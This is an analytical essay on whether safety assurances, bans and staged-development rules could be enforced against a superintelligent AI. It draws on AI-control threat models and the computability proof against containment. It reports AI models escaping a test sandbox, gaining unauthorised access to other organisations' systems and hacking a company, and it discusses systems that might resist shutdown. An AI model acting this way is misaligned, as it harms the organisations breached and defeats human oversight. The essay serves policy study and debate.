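# Whether AI safety assurances can be enforced against a superintelligence

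## What a safety assurance is and what enforcing one requires

A safety assurance is a public statement by a company or a government that an AI system is, or will stay, within stated limits of risk. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, often promise to test a model before release, monitor it in use, and hold it back if it proves unsafe. Much of the AI policy debate is about whether these assurances would still mean anything if someone built a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. (The White House has used "super intelligence" much more loosely in 2026, as a name for AI in general.) Some critics think nobody could enforce an assurance against such a system. Others think that verification, developing AI in stages, and binding law could keep enforcement possible.

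On 30 November 2026, two of the leading AI developers addressed the question. OpenAI published a statement that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". It said this applied even to perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI whose aims match what its developers intend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same point in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, disclosed a training delay and called for legislation, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

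The two companies differ slightly on where the danger lies. Amodei warned in September that capabilities could outrun researchers' ability to understand and control them, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says loss of control depends on how carefully a developer trains a model, how well people can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or has a duty, to hold it back. On that view, control depends mostly on careful work and restraint, and rules can require both. OpenAI worries about the capability gap, which is how far a system's abilities exceed those of the people and tools that check it. If a wide enough gap can make control impossible by itself, then careful work doesn't help past that point, and the only useful rule is one that keeps the gap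 from growing that wide.

### Four kinds of assurance

The simplest kind of safety assurance is a company policy, which a developer writes for itself. Anthropic, for example, has set a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which stricter safeguards are required. It will reach this threshold when help from its own AI lets the company make two years of progress in one year. By then, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human work.

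Several developers can also make a joint pledge. The current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei credits with advocating outside evaluators across the industry. Company policies and joint pledges are voluntary commitments, since no statute obliges a developer to make or keep them. A statute, such as the European Union's AI Act, adds a public authority that can act on a breach. A treaty would extend this enforcement across borders. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed a counterpart for AI that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above a threshold of capability or resources.

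These run roughly from weak to strong in that order, but a statute that asks only for a document may change less than a policy that a company takes seriously. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps its own scaling policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that companies will, if necessary, file one thing for the law and do another "for real". That is a harsh reading, since the two documents may simply serve different readers, but he is right that it is hard to specify a mandatory risk report that a determined company could not game.

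The most capable AI systems are currently governed mainly by the weakest form of assurance, voluntary commitments from laboratories. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and includes these commitments because they are the mechanism actually in use at the frontier. For treaty inspection, Rost had to use the nuclear case as an analogy.

### Binding the developer and binding the system

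When a developer promises to test a model before release, it commits itself to an action. When it promises that the model will never deceive a user, it is predicting how a machine will behave. Unlike people and companies, a model does not sign contracts, own assets or answer to courts, and whether it stays within its limits depends on its alignment and the technical barriers around it.

Either promise can fail without the other. A company may run every test it promised, honestly and on time, and still release a system that escapes its control because the tests missed something. Another may skip the tests and release a model that turns out to be harmless. Compliance records are therefore weak evidence of how systems will behave, and a system behaving well does little to show that its developer keeps promises.

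Much of the public dispute confuses enforcing rules against a superintelligence with enforcing them against the people who would build it. For example, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, uses the slogan "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The ban would apply to the people who would build such an AI, so it doesn't depend on a law being able to control the AI itself. Those people need chips, electricity and staff, all of which a state can find. One can therefore consistently believe that governments could enforce a ban on building a superintelligence even if nobody could enforce anything against a finished one. It is also consistent to believe that a government may lack the will to restrain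 companies even if their systems would have been perfectly controllable.

The two parties are still connected, because many rules for developers require a judgment about the system. Some rules can be checked without understanding the model. An inspector can check whether a company exceeded a limit on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), observed a waiting period, or admitted embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's). Other rules require understanding the model. A company might have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. Or it might have to show monitorability, which is how well people can tell from a model's outputs and inner workings what it is doing and why.

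Rules that depend on understanding the model should weaken as the capability gap grows, while a compute limit or a waiting period should keep its meaning. Such limits are crude, however, since a training run under the compute limit can still produce a dangerous model. Rost gives some support for this pattern. He writes that oversight assumes overseers can evaluate what they oversee. That assumption holds for COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use in sentencing, which does barely better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending. Its workings are obscure only because they are a trade secret, so disclosure would solve the problem. Frontier models, however, can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and Rost thinks that even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and training logs does not solve the problem.

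Rost's evidence does not fully support his thesis. He made all the ratings himself, and he grants that his six cases cannot separate the effect of capable systems from the effect of immature institutions. The distinction matters because better law could repair an immature institution more easily than a gap in understanding.

### Five conditions of enforcement

Enforcing a rule requires a standard clear enough that a breach can be identified, a way to detect breaches, a way to attribute them to someone, the power to impose a penalty or halt that changes what happens, and action before the harm is irreversible. Anthropic's threshold is a good test case for these requirements because an outside body has recently examined it.

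Anthropic's threshold of "two years of progress in one" is loose enough that a breach would be difficult to prove. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is exactly the threshold. But METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times, as Rodriguez reports, so Anthropic could be well short of the threshold or well past it. METR also attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If only that share counts, then on simple arithmetic the AI contributed 0.8 of the extra year, and the company made 1.8 years of progress in one, just under the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reprints a comment in which Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the threshold as already crossed. Anthropic had said in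 August that its models had not reached it. The standard allows all of these readings, so people can disagree about whether it has been met without anyone being dishonest.

Detection means finding out that something happened, and in this case it depended on access. METR's evidence included scores for three internal models that were better than anything Anthropic had released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at the public models can still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from a single jump. So an outsider with a subscription and a good benchmark could have missed the acceleration. The public has to take much of the finding on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

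Attribution is easy when one company is under examination and much harder after an accident. If an AI agent damages a hospital's network, investigators have to work out whose model it was, who was running it, and whether any person was at fault. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants companies to be held responsible for harm they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care". This ordinary legal standard requires both a cause and a fault. If a system did something that a careful developer could not have foreseen, the developer may clearly have caused the harm without being at fault.

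Enforcement also requires a finding to have consequences. A sanction penalises a breach after it happens, while stop power, the legal authority to block a model's training, internal use or release, can be used beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration has both for medical devices: it can order recalls, require new labels and withdraw permission to sell. Rost rates its accountability as strong, and most of the more than 1,250 AI devices it had authorised by early 2025 are narrow enough for its reviewers to assess. Anthropic's threshold is part of a company policy, so Anthropic is first responsible for remedying a breach. Much of the new legislative debate is about changing that, and Common Dreams lists government authority to block unsafe models among Amodei's proposals. Mowshowitz asks whether mandatory tests and audits have teeth, which is the right question to ask of any such scheme.

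The last condition is that enforcement must happen in time. Rost takes his account of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who requires that a forum be able to obtain information, demand a justification and impose consequences. None of these requirements sets a deadline, because most institutions can correct their mistakes later, but with AI the delay itself may be the failure. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's original measurements, the length of task that frontier models can complete doubled every four months. At that rate, by the time a regulator has spent a year reaching a decision about a system, its successors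 can handle tasks eight times as long.

### When a rule deters

The economics of law has a standard way of combining several of these conditions. Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), treated the potential offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against its expected cost. For a company that cares only about the average outcome, a rule deters a breach only if

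g < p × F

where g is the gain from the breach, F is the penalty, and p is the probability that the company has to pay it. That probability is itself a product. The enforcer must detect the breach, attribute it, and win the case. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, p is only about 51%.

In an invented example, a company must by law spend six weeks testing a new model before using it internally. Skipping the tests would be worth $200 million to the company, and the fine is $1 billion. At a 50% chance of paying the fine, the expected penalty is $500 million, so the company does better to run the tests. If that chance fell below 20% and nothing else changed, the expected penalty would be less than the $200 million gained by skipping them.

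| Probability of paying | Expected penalty | Does the $1 billion fine deter? | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 million | Yes | more than $400 million |
| 20% | $200 million | Break-even | more than $1 billion |
| 10% | $100 million | No | more than $2 billion |
| 1% | $10 million | No | more than $20 billion |

The fine needed is g divided by p, so each halving of the probability doubles it. A legislature can keep raising the fine, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If a court could collect at most $10 billion from this company, no fine would deter it when the probability is below 2%.

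For some rules, p need not fall as AI improves. A company that skips a required six-week wait leaves evidence in calendars and server logs, and employees who could report it, however capable the model is. But if the rule forbids running a model that is not safe enough, someone has to be able to tell whether the model is safe enough, and the chance of that shrinks as the capability gap widens.

The gain, g, can also change. Delay puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says that its pause in training and evaluation in September came "at a real competitive cost", and it complains of making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. g grows as a developer comes to believe it is closer to an enormous prize, so a fine that was adequate for a chatbot may be trivial compared with the value of a lead in superintelligence.

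Becker's condition leaves out the reasons companies obey rules other than fear of fines. Amodei argues that recruits and customers reward responsible practice, which would lower the gain from a breach even without a regulator. Deterrence also depends on the company's own estimate of p, which may be too high or too low.

A more serious limit is that a penalty works only if someone can still collect it after the harm. If the harm is permanent loss of control, no one can collect F. Stop power avoids this problem by removing the gain in advance, but it requires earlier detection. The calculation also applies only to the developer. A model has no money to lose, and whether anything could act as a penalty for it depends on the model's goals.

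### How capable the systems are now

In at least one field, AI has helped produce work that an expert cannot yet fully follow. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He made it with Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line". *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, certified the result a day later. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, too many for a person to reasonably check by hand, and Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of it, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026).

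The same generation of models is unremarkable at other tasks. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects, the best model in November met the required standard on 41.25%, El País reports in *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*. That is far from success in nearly every domain, but it is almost double the 21.25% achieved by Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had launched only in September.

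Agents' performance is just as uneven inside the laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes data from OpenAI and Google as proof that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on tidy test problems and are moving further from messy real work. He has a point about the tests, but he uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found its doubling. A success rate that doubles in seven months is still a concern for anyone designing rules that take years to pass.

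None of this amounts to superintelligence as defined above, but it is hard to say how close it comes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One cause, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), is that a test can show the limit of a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest problems in METR's set. METR estimated that it could complete tasks 12 hours long, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the estimate could not have settled whether the model exceeded a legal threshold of 24 hours.

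## The case that no assurance can bind a superintelligence

Some critics think that every safety assurance about a superintelligence is empty. They accept that a government can fine a company or imprison an executive, but deny that anyone could make the finished system stay within a limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligent agents would absorb their makers' power instead of adding to it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has spent years collecting reasons to think that nobody can control advanced AI. Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, tells governments in *Governments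 Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) not to wait for "another warning shot".

### How the five conditions fail

Enforcement needs a clear standard, and "the system stays under human control" is not one. Yampolskiy, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it may take the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good, and it doesn't wait for orders, so there is no order for it to break. With each step, the car becomes more helpful and the passenger decides less. A superintelligence would be most valuable under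 delegated control, because people could hand it whole problems when they can't work out the steps themselves, but a regulator would also find it hardest to define a breach there.

The critics spend most of their effort on the detection condition. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the chess program Stockfish. A human player can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but can predict with great confidence who will win. They argue that an overseer would be in the same position with a superintelligence, and so couldn't list in advance the moves to watch for. Some moves may not even look like moves. Their book compares us to Aztec soldiers who see a European ship for the first time and have no concept of a gun. Aguirre adds the problem of speed. He imagines a chief executive who lives far more slowly than everyone else in the company. The executive can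 keep the title and still sign documents, but the staff will have settled most questions before the executive has understood them.

The critics say much less about attribution, since their argument depends little on it. If a superintelligence did something terrible, people might well know which system did it and which company built it, but that knowledge would be useless unless someone could act on it.

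Miotti calls superintelligence "the ultimate principal-agent problem" in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests, as a builder does with a client. The client can withhold payment or sue, but neither penalty works on a model, which owns nothing. The closest equivalent is to shut the model down or retrain it. That might matter to a system that has goals, because it can't pursue them while switched off. But the threat only works if people can still carry it out, which is the point in dispute. It would not deter a system that could prevent its own shutdown, and a system that expects to gain that ability later has a reason to behave well until then.

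Finally, developers may not have time to correct a mistake. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what broke. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method stops working once a system can defeat the people in charge of it. A failure after that point would leave nobody able to correct it, so the developers' method has to work the first time they rely on it. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach after launch. The British government's AI Security Institute raised a similar but less certain worry in December 2025, when it warned of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems", a line that Lord Hunt of Kings Heath quotes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

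Stockfish can beat every human alive at chess, but any of them can still close the program because it can only make chess moves. Being unable to predict a system is dangerous only if the system can do a great deal. The Stockfish comparison therefore assumes that a superintelligence would have a very wide range of actions available, and the whole argument shares this weakness.

### The proof from computability

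Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, gave part of this argument a mathematical form. They asked whether anyone could write a program, here called Harm, that always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether running any other program on a given input would harm people. Containment would then be simple in principle, because people could check every program with Harm first and run only those that pass.

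They showed that Harm can't exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The problem is to write a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose someone has written such a program, H. Someone else can then write a program, C, that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. C then runs forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever".

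When C is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H answers about it, so H is wrong. Every candidate for H fails in this way.

The link to harm takes one more construction:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, N, that first runs T on I in a sealed simulation, where it can hurt nobody.
3. Add a last instruction to N, to be reached only if T finishes, that does something harmful.
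4. Ask Harm about N.

If T stops, N goes on to the last instruction and someone gets hurt. If T runs forever, N never gets that far. In symbols,

Harm(N) = "yes" if and only if T stops on I.

Anyone who had Harm could therefore use it to solve the halting problem for every T and I. That is impossible, so the procedure Harm cannot exist. The paper also argues, for a closely related reason, that no general test can decide whether a program is superintelligent.

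The proof is sound, and it rules out a single test that gives the right answer for all possible programs. It leaves open whether someone can establish that one particular program is safe, which is easy for some programs, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. People often take the theorem to show, wrongly, that nobody could ever know whether a given AI system is safe.

The proof doesn't depend on intelligence either, since N could be a few lines long. The theorem therefore applies to payroll software as much as to a superintelligence, yet engineers have still proved useful things about particular programs. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. They could do so because they wrote the code with the proof in mind.

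A regulator can approve only the systems that someone has shown to be safe and refuse the rest. Turing's result doesn't prevent this, because the regulator doesn't have to judge every system correctly and may refuse harmless ones by mistake. The Linux operating system already takes this approach with small programs that users load into its core. An automatic checker admits a program only if it can establish that the program will finish and will stay within its own memory. The checker rejects some safe programs because it can't analyze them, and programmers have to rewrite those.

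A rule that requires proof of safety also rejects good systems that can't be proven safe, and for AI it would currently reject very many. Nobody can prove anything close to "this model will not harm people" about a frontier model, and nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to use in such a proof. A regulator who insisted on proof would approve nothing. That would amount to a ban, but it would result from the present state of the science, which could improve. The theorem will still be true in a century, but by then it may have no bearing on what regulators can approve.

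Turing's result concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program running on it without outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state, and in principle a checker could wait to see which. But a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so no one could wait long enough.

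Yampolskiy uses similar logic when he imagines ordering a fully obedient AI to disobey. It can't comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This shows that no AI can obey every conceivable order, but the same is true of soldiers and waiters, whom other people direct reasonably well. These results refute only one kind of assurance, the promise of a universal test that will catch every dangerous system and pass every safe one. The case against weaker promises has to rest on facts about AI.

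### What has to be true

The argument depends on four premises. The system must be far more capable than its overseers, it must have aims whose pursuit would harm people, it must be able to act in the world, and its overseers must get no usable warning. People often confuse two conclusions that these premises support, namely that nobody could enforce an assurance against the system and that building it would end in disaster.

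A large gap and real-world reach are enough for the first conclusion, whatever the system's aims. If a superintelligence happened to be kind, the assurance that it would harm no one would come true, but nobody would have enforced it. OpenAI conceded roughly this in November when it applied its warning about control to perfectly aligned AI too. The second conclusion also requires harmful aims and a lack of warning. A ban makes sense only if the second conclusion is at least fairly likely, so unenforceability alone can't justify one.

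The most prominent recent claim about the gap between human and AI abilities came from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on 22 November 2026, adding that what people do over the next year would matter greatly. Common Dreams reports that he expects coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. He warned that people might lose control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

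There is reason to take this forecast seriously, since Wang knows what one of the leading laboratories is building, but also to be cautious, since he is selling it. It's hard to say what "1,000 times smarter" would mean or how to measure it. Other scientists flatly disagree with the forecast. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, responding to the same wave of warnings, said that there is no risk of superintelligence coming and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology. Wang doesn't share the critics' conclusion either. He believes the industry can build technology that leaves people with more say over their lives if it departs from its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that a government should make it do so.

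The premise about aims is the most disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares base it on how developers make AI systems. Developers don't write a model's aims into it directly. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and whatever aims result are a by-product. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, yet humans went on to invent sweeteners that contain no energy. An AI's aims might likewise match its training closely at first, then diverge from it once the system had new options. Almost any aim is also easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a system with odd but harmless-sounding goals could end up competing with people for what they need, though Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect it to be malicious.

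The argument is serious, but it is about what tends to happen, and it relies heavily on the analogy with evolution. Developers can, to some degree, inspect their models and change their methods partway through, which evolution couldn't do. The critics reply that current models' good behavior is weak evidence about what a much stronger system would do, which matters most to people who want to advance in stages.

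A reply to Miotti, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, goes further and dismisses the whole scenario as a science-fiction trope. It argues that the claim becomes much more plausible if readers replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". An AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine, and a ban might lose us the vaccine. That is a fair point about the benefits a ban might lose, but a poor answer to the premise, since a technology can be capable of both, and the good outcome depends on the system doing what people want. The reply also overlooks that Miotti wants to prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI alone. How much a ban would lose depends on whether the vaccine needs a superintelligence, which the reply doesn't address.

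Reach is the easiest premise to support, because much weaker systems already have some. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and that Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company. Some of this reach was accidental, as when Meta misconfigured its test and gave the model internet access it shouldn't have had. But developers also grant reach on purpose, because an agent that can't act on other systems is of little use.

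The same incidents count against the premise that there will be no warning. People found out about every one of them, and society survived them all. Miotti accepts that there has already been at least one warning shot when he tells governments not to wait for another. The strict version of the premise is therefore false. The critics need a weaker version, either that warnings come from systems too weak to win and people can learn too little from them about the first system that could, or that governments will ignore the warnings. The claim about governments has some evidence behind it, since Congress has passed no law in response.

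A rough calculation shows what the premises do together. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a very large gap within the period they care about. Given the gap, they put the chance of real-world reach at 90%. Given both, they put harmful aims at 30%, and given all three, they think there's a 50% chance that no usable warning comes. These figures are invented. They multiply to

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.07,

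or about 7%. Most people would call a 7% chance of losing control of the world intolerable, so one needn't be as sure as Yudkowsky and Soares to want something drastic. But at these figures a ban isn't the only drastic thing available. Better alignment research that halved the 30% would halve the total, and so would better monitoring that halved the last 50%.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the invented 30%. They think a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly have harmful aims, and they don't think anyone knows how to make that less likely or see how a warning would help. In their view, that leaves only the first factor to change, which is whether anyone builds a superintelligence. So although the claim about enforcement rests on the gap and reach premises, the choice between a ban and milder policies depends on the aims premise, which has the least direct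 evidence on either side.

### Prohibition before the system exists

If nobody can enforce limits on a finished superintelligence, the time to act is before it exists. Those who draw this conclusion disagree sharply with people who want to slow development. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That is too strong, even by the standards of his own side. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a delay of eighty years "might well be enough". They too value time, but think a few months of it are worth very little.

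Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that a licensing system could make matters worse. They say regulators can't judge models one at a time because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might later do. Licensed companies could therefore keep acting dangerously with "a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them.

A prohibition still has to define what it prohibits. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) separates AI developments that governments must prevent, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from the general and powerful systems that they must manage. The category of managed systems can have grey areas, but Aguirre wants prohibited developments to have definitions "as crisp as possible", along with practical verification and enforcement. He would build the rules around specialised chips, which are scarce and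 easy to count. Compute limits are crude but easy to check. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a very low one, under which nobody would be free to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a forbidden system by what it can do and sets no compute threshold. A system counts if it shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

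The first half of that definition was very wide, since a good chatbot arguably already matches people on a broad range of tasks. The wording had tightened by the time the bill was introduced. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the press release, which defines a superintelligence as a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This is closer to the usual meaning, but someone still has to decide when a system meets the definition, and the critics themselves argue that people are bad at that judgment when it matters most. The capability definition also gives developers a reason not to test for superintelligence, because they face ruin if they have built one.

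Two other parts of the bill reduce this problem by acting earlier. The first would freeze development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans before they began development and get final approval before any public release. The second would ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Banning these precursors leaves a margin for error that a ban on superintelligence alone would lack. But a strict reading of the deception criterion could cover models that millions of people now use, so the department would have to specify what kind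 of deception counts, and how much.

The freeze is probably the easiest part to enforce, because an inspector would only have to show that a company was developing an advanced system, not what the system could do. That requires a clear definition of "advanced", and a compute threshold would be the natural choice.

Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. No fine could be a heavier penalty for a company, so whether the law deters companies would depend almost entirely on the chance of being caught and convicted. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. That clause is hard to reconcile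 with the argument for the bill, because if officials could safely find and destroy a superintelligence, the critics would be wrong about how hard it is to control. The clause makes more sense for a system that someone has built but not yet run, or one that only just meets the definition.

The bill has little chance in its present form. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, although current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in the week the bill was introduced that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", though he seems to have meant AI in general. After November's midterm elections, Sanders addressed his demand to "the new Democratic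 majority". Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so a new majority would have to introduce a new bill, which Trump could veto. Some allies in the safety movement also have reservations. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

A similar bill in Britain faces a similar obstacle. Alex Sobel, an MP, introduced it on 8 September, and Miotti describes it as the first in the world to prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

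### A ban is also an assurance

One objection is that a ban is also a safety assurance, because it is a government's promise that nobody will build a certain kind of AI. If assurances about superintelligence are worthless, why would a ban be different?

The critics answer the charge of inconsistency by pointing out that a ban binds people, who can go to prison, and that it applies before there is any superintelligence to control.

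The critics' case that the law would work still depends on what governments believe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no leader who understood the danger would want to cheat, because cheating would be suicide. They admit that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, though they think those odds are badly wrong. But many informed people hold similar views, including some who run AI companies. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A leader who agreed with him would see a treaty as a handicap and have a motive to break it.

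If a leader doesn't believe in the danger, Yudkowsky and Soares propose pressure and then force. They say that if a state pressed ahead regardless, the others might have to attack it, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Miotti prefers to begin with bilateral agreements, and Hunt argues that the great military powers share an interest in a moratorium because each of them could lose control of its own weapons. Both are plausible places to start, but neither deals with a government that doesn't believe in the danger. A threat of war also makes it more serious to be wrong about who has broken the rules.

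Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the nuclear record, saying humanity has done "a pretty good job" of managing proliferation. By ordinary standards that's right. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them, and none has used one in war since 1945. But North Korea got its weapons in defiance of the rules, and the world could live with that because a state can have a bomb without using it. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, one successful builder of superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, so a ban that worked only as well as nuclear non-proliferation would have failed. Whether a ban could do better, when the technology's main ingredients are also in ordinary commercial use, depends on how well governments can find the chips and the people.

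## The case for advancing in stages under a legal power to stop

People who want to advance in stages can accept that nobody could enforce a limit on a system far more capable than its overseers, but they argue that no overseer ever has to try. Developers would make their models more capable in small steps, outsiders would check each model before anyone relied on it, and a public authority could refuse the next step. The authority would only ever face a system slightly more capable than the last one it understood.

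The argument resembles a mathematical proof by induction. Suppose people can reliably check any system that is no more than a certain distance ahead of them. They check a model within that distance, find it safe, and use it to help check the next one, which can be stronger because their reach has grown. If no step exceeds their reach, they can continue indefinitely, and even a superintelligence at the end of the series would be only one step ahead of the people and tools checking it. But if people wrongly approve even one model, they will use a flawed tool to judge its successors, and the mistake may spread unnoticed.

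Companies already had a voluntary version of this. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended their "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises certain safeguards if its models reach a certain ability. He granted that these were often vague and thinly justified, and compared them to a minimum viable product, a rough first version released to learn what is wrong with it. Mature research on AI risk could take decades, so he thought companies should try something and keep revising it. The newer proposals keep the stages and add legal force. This makes vagueness a bigger problem than it is in a company policy, which the company can revise every few months, because a court will struggle to enforce a vague statute.

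### Amodei's five principles

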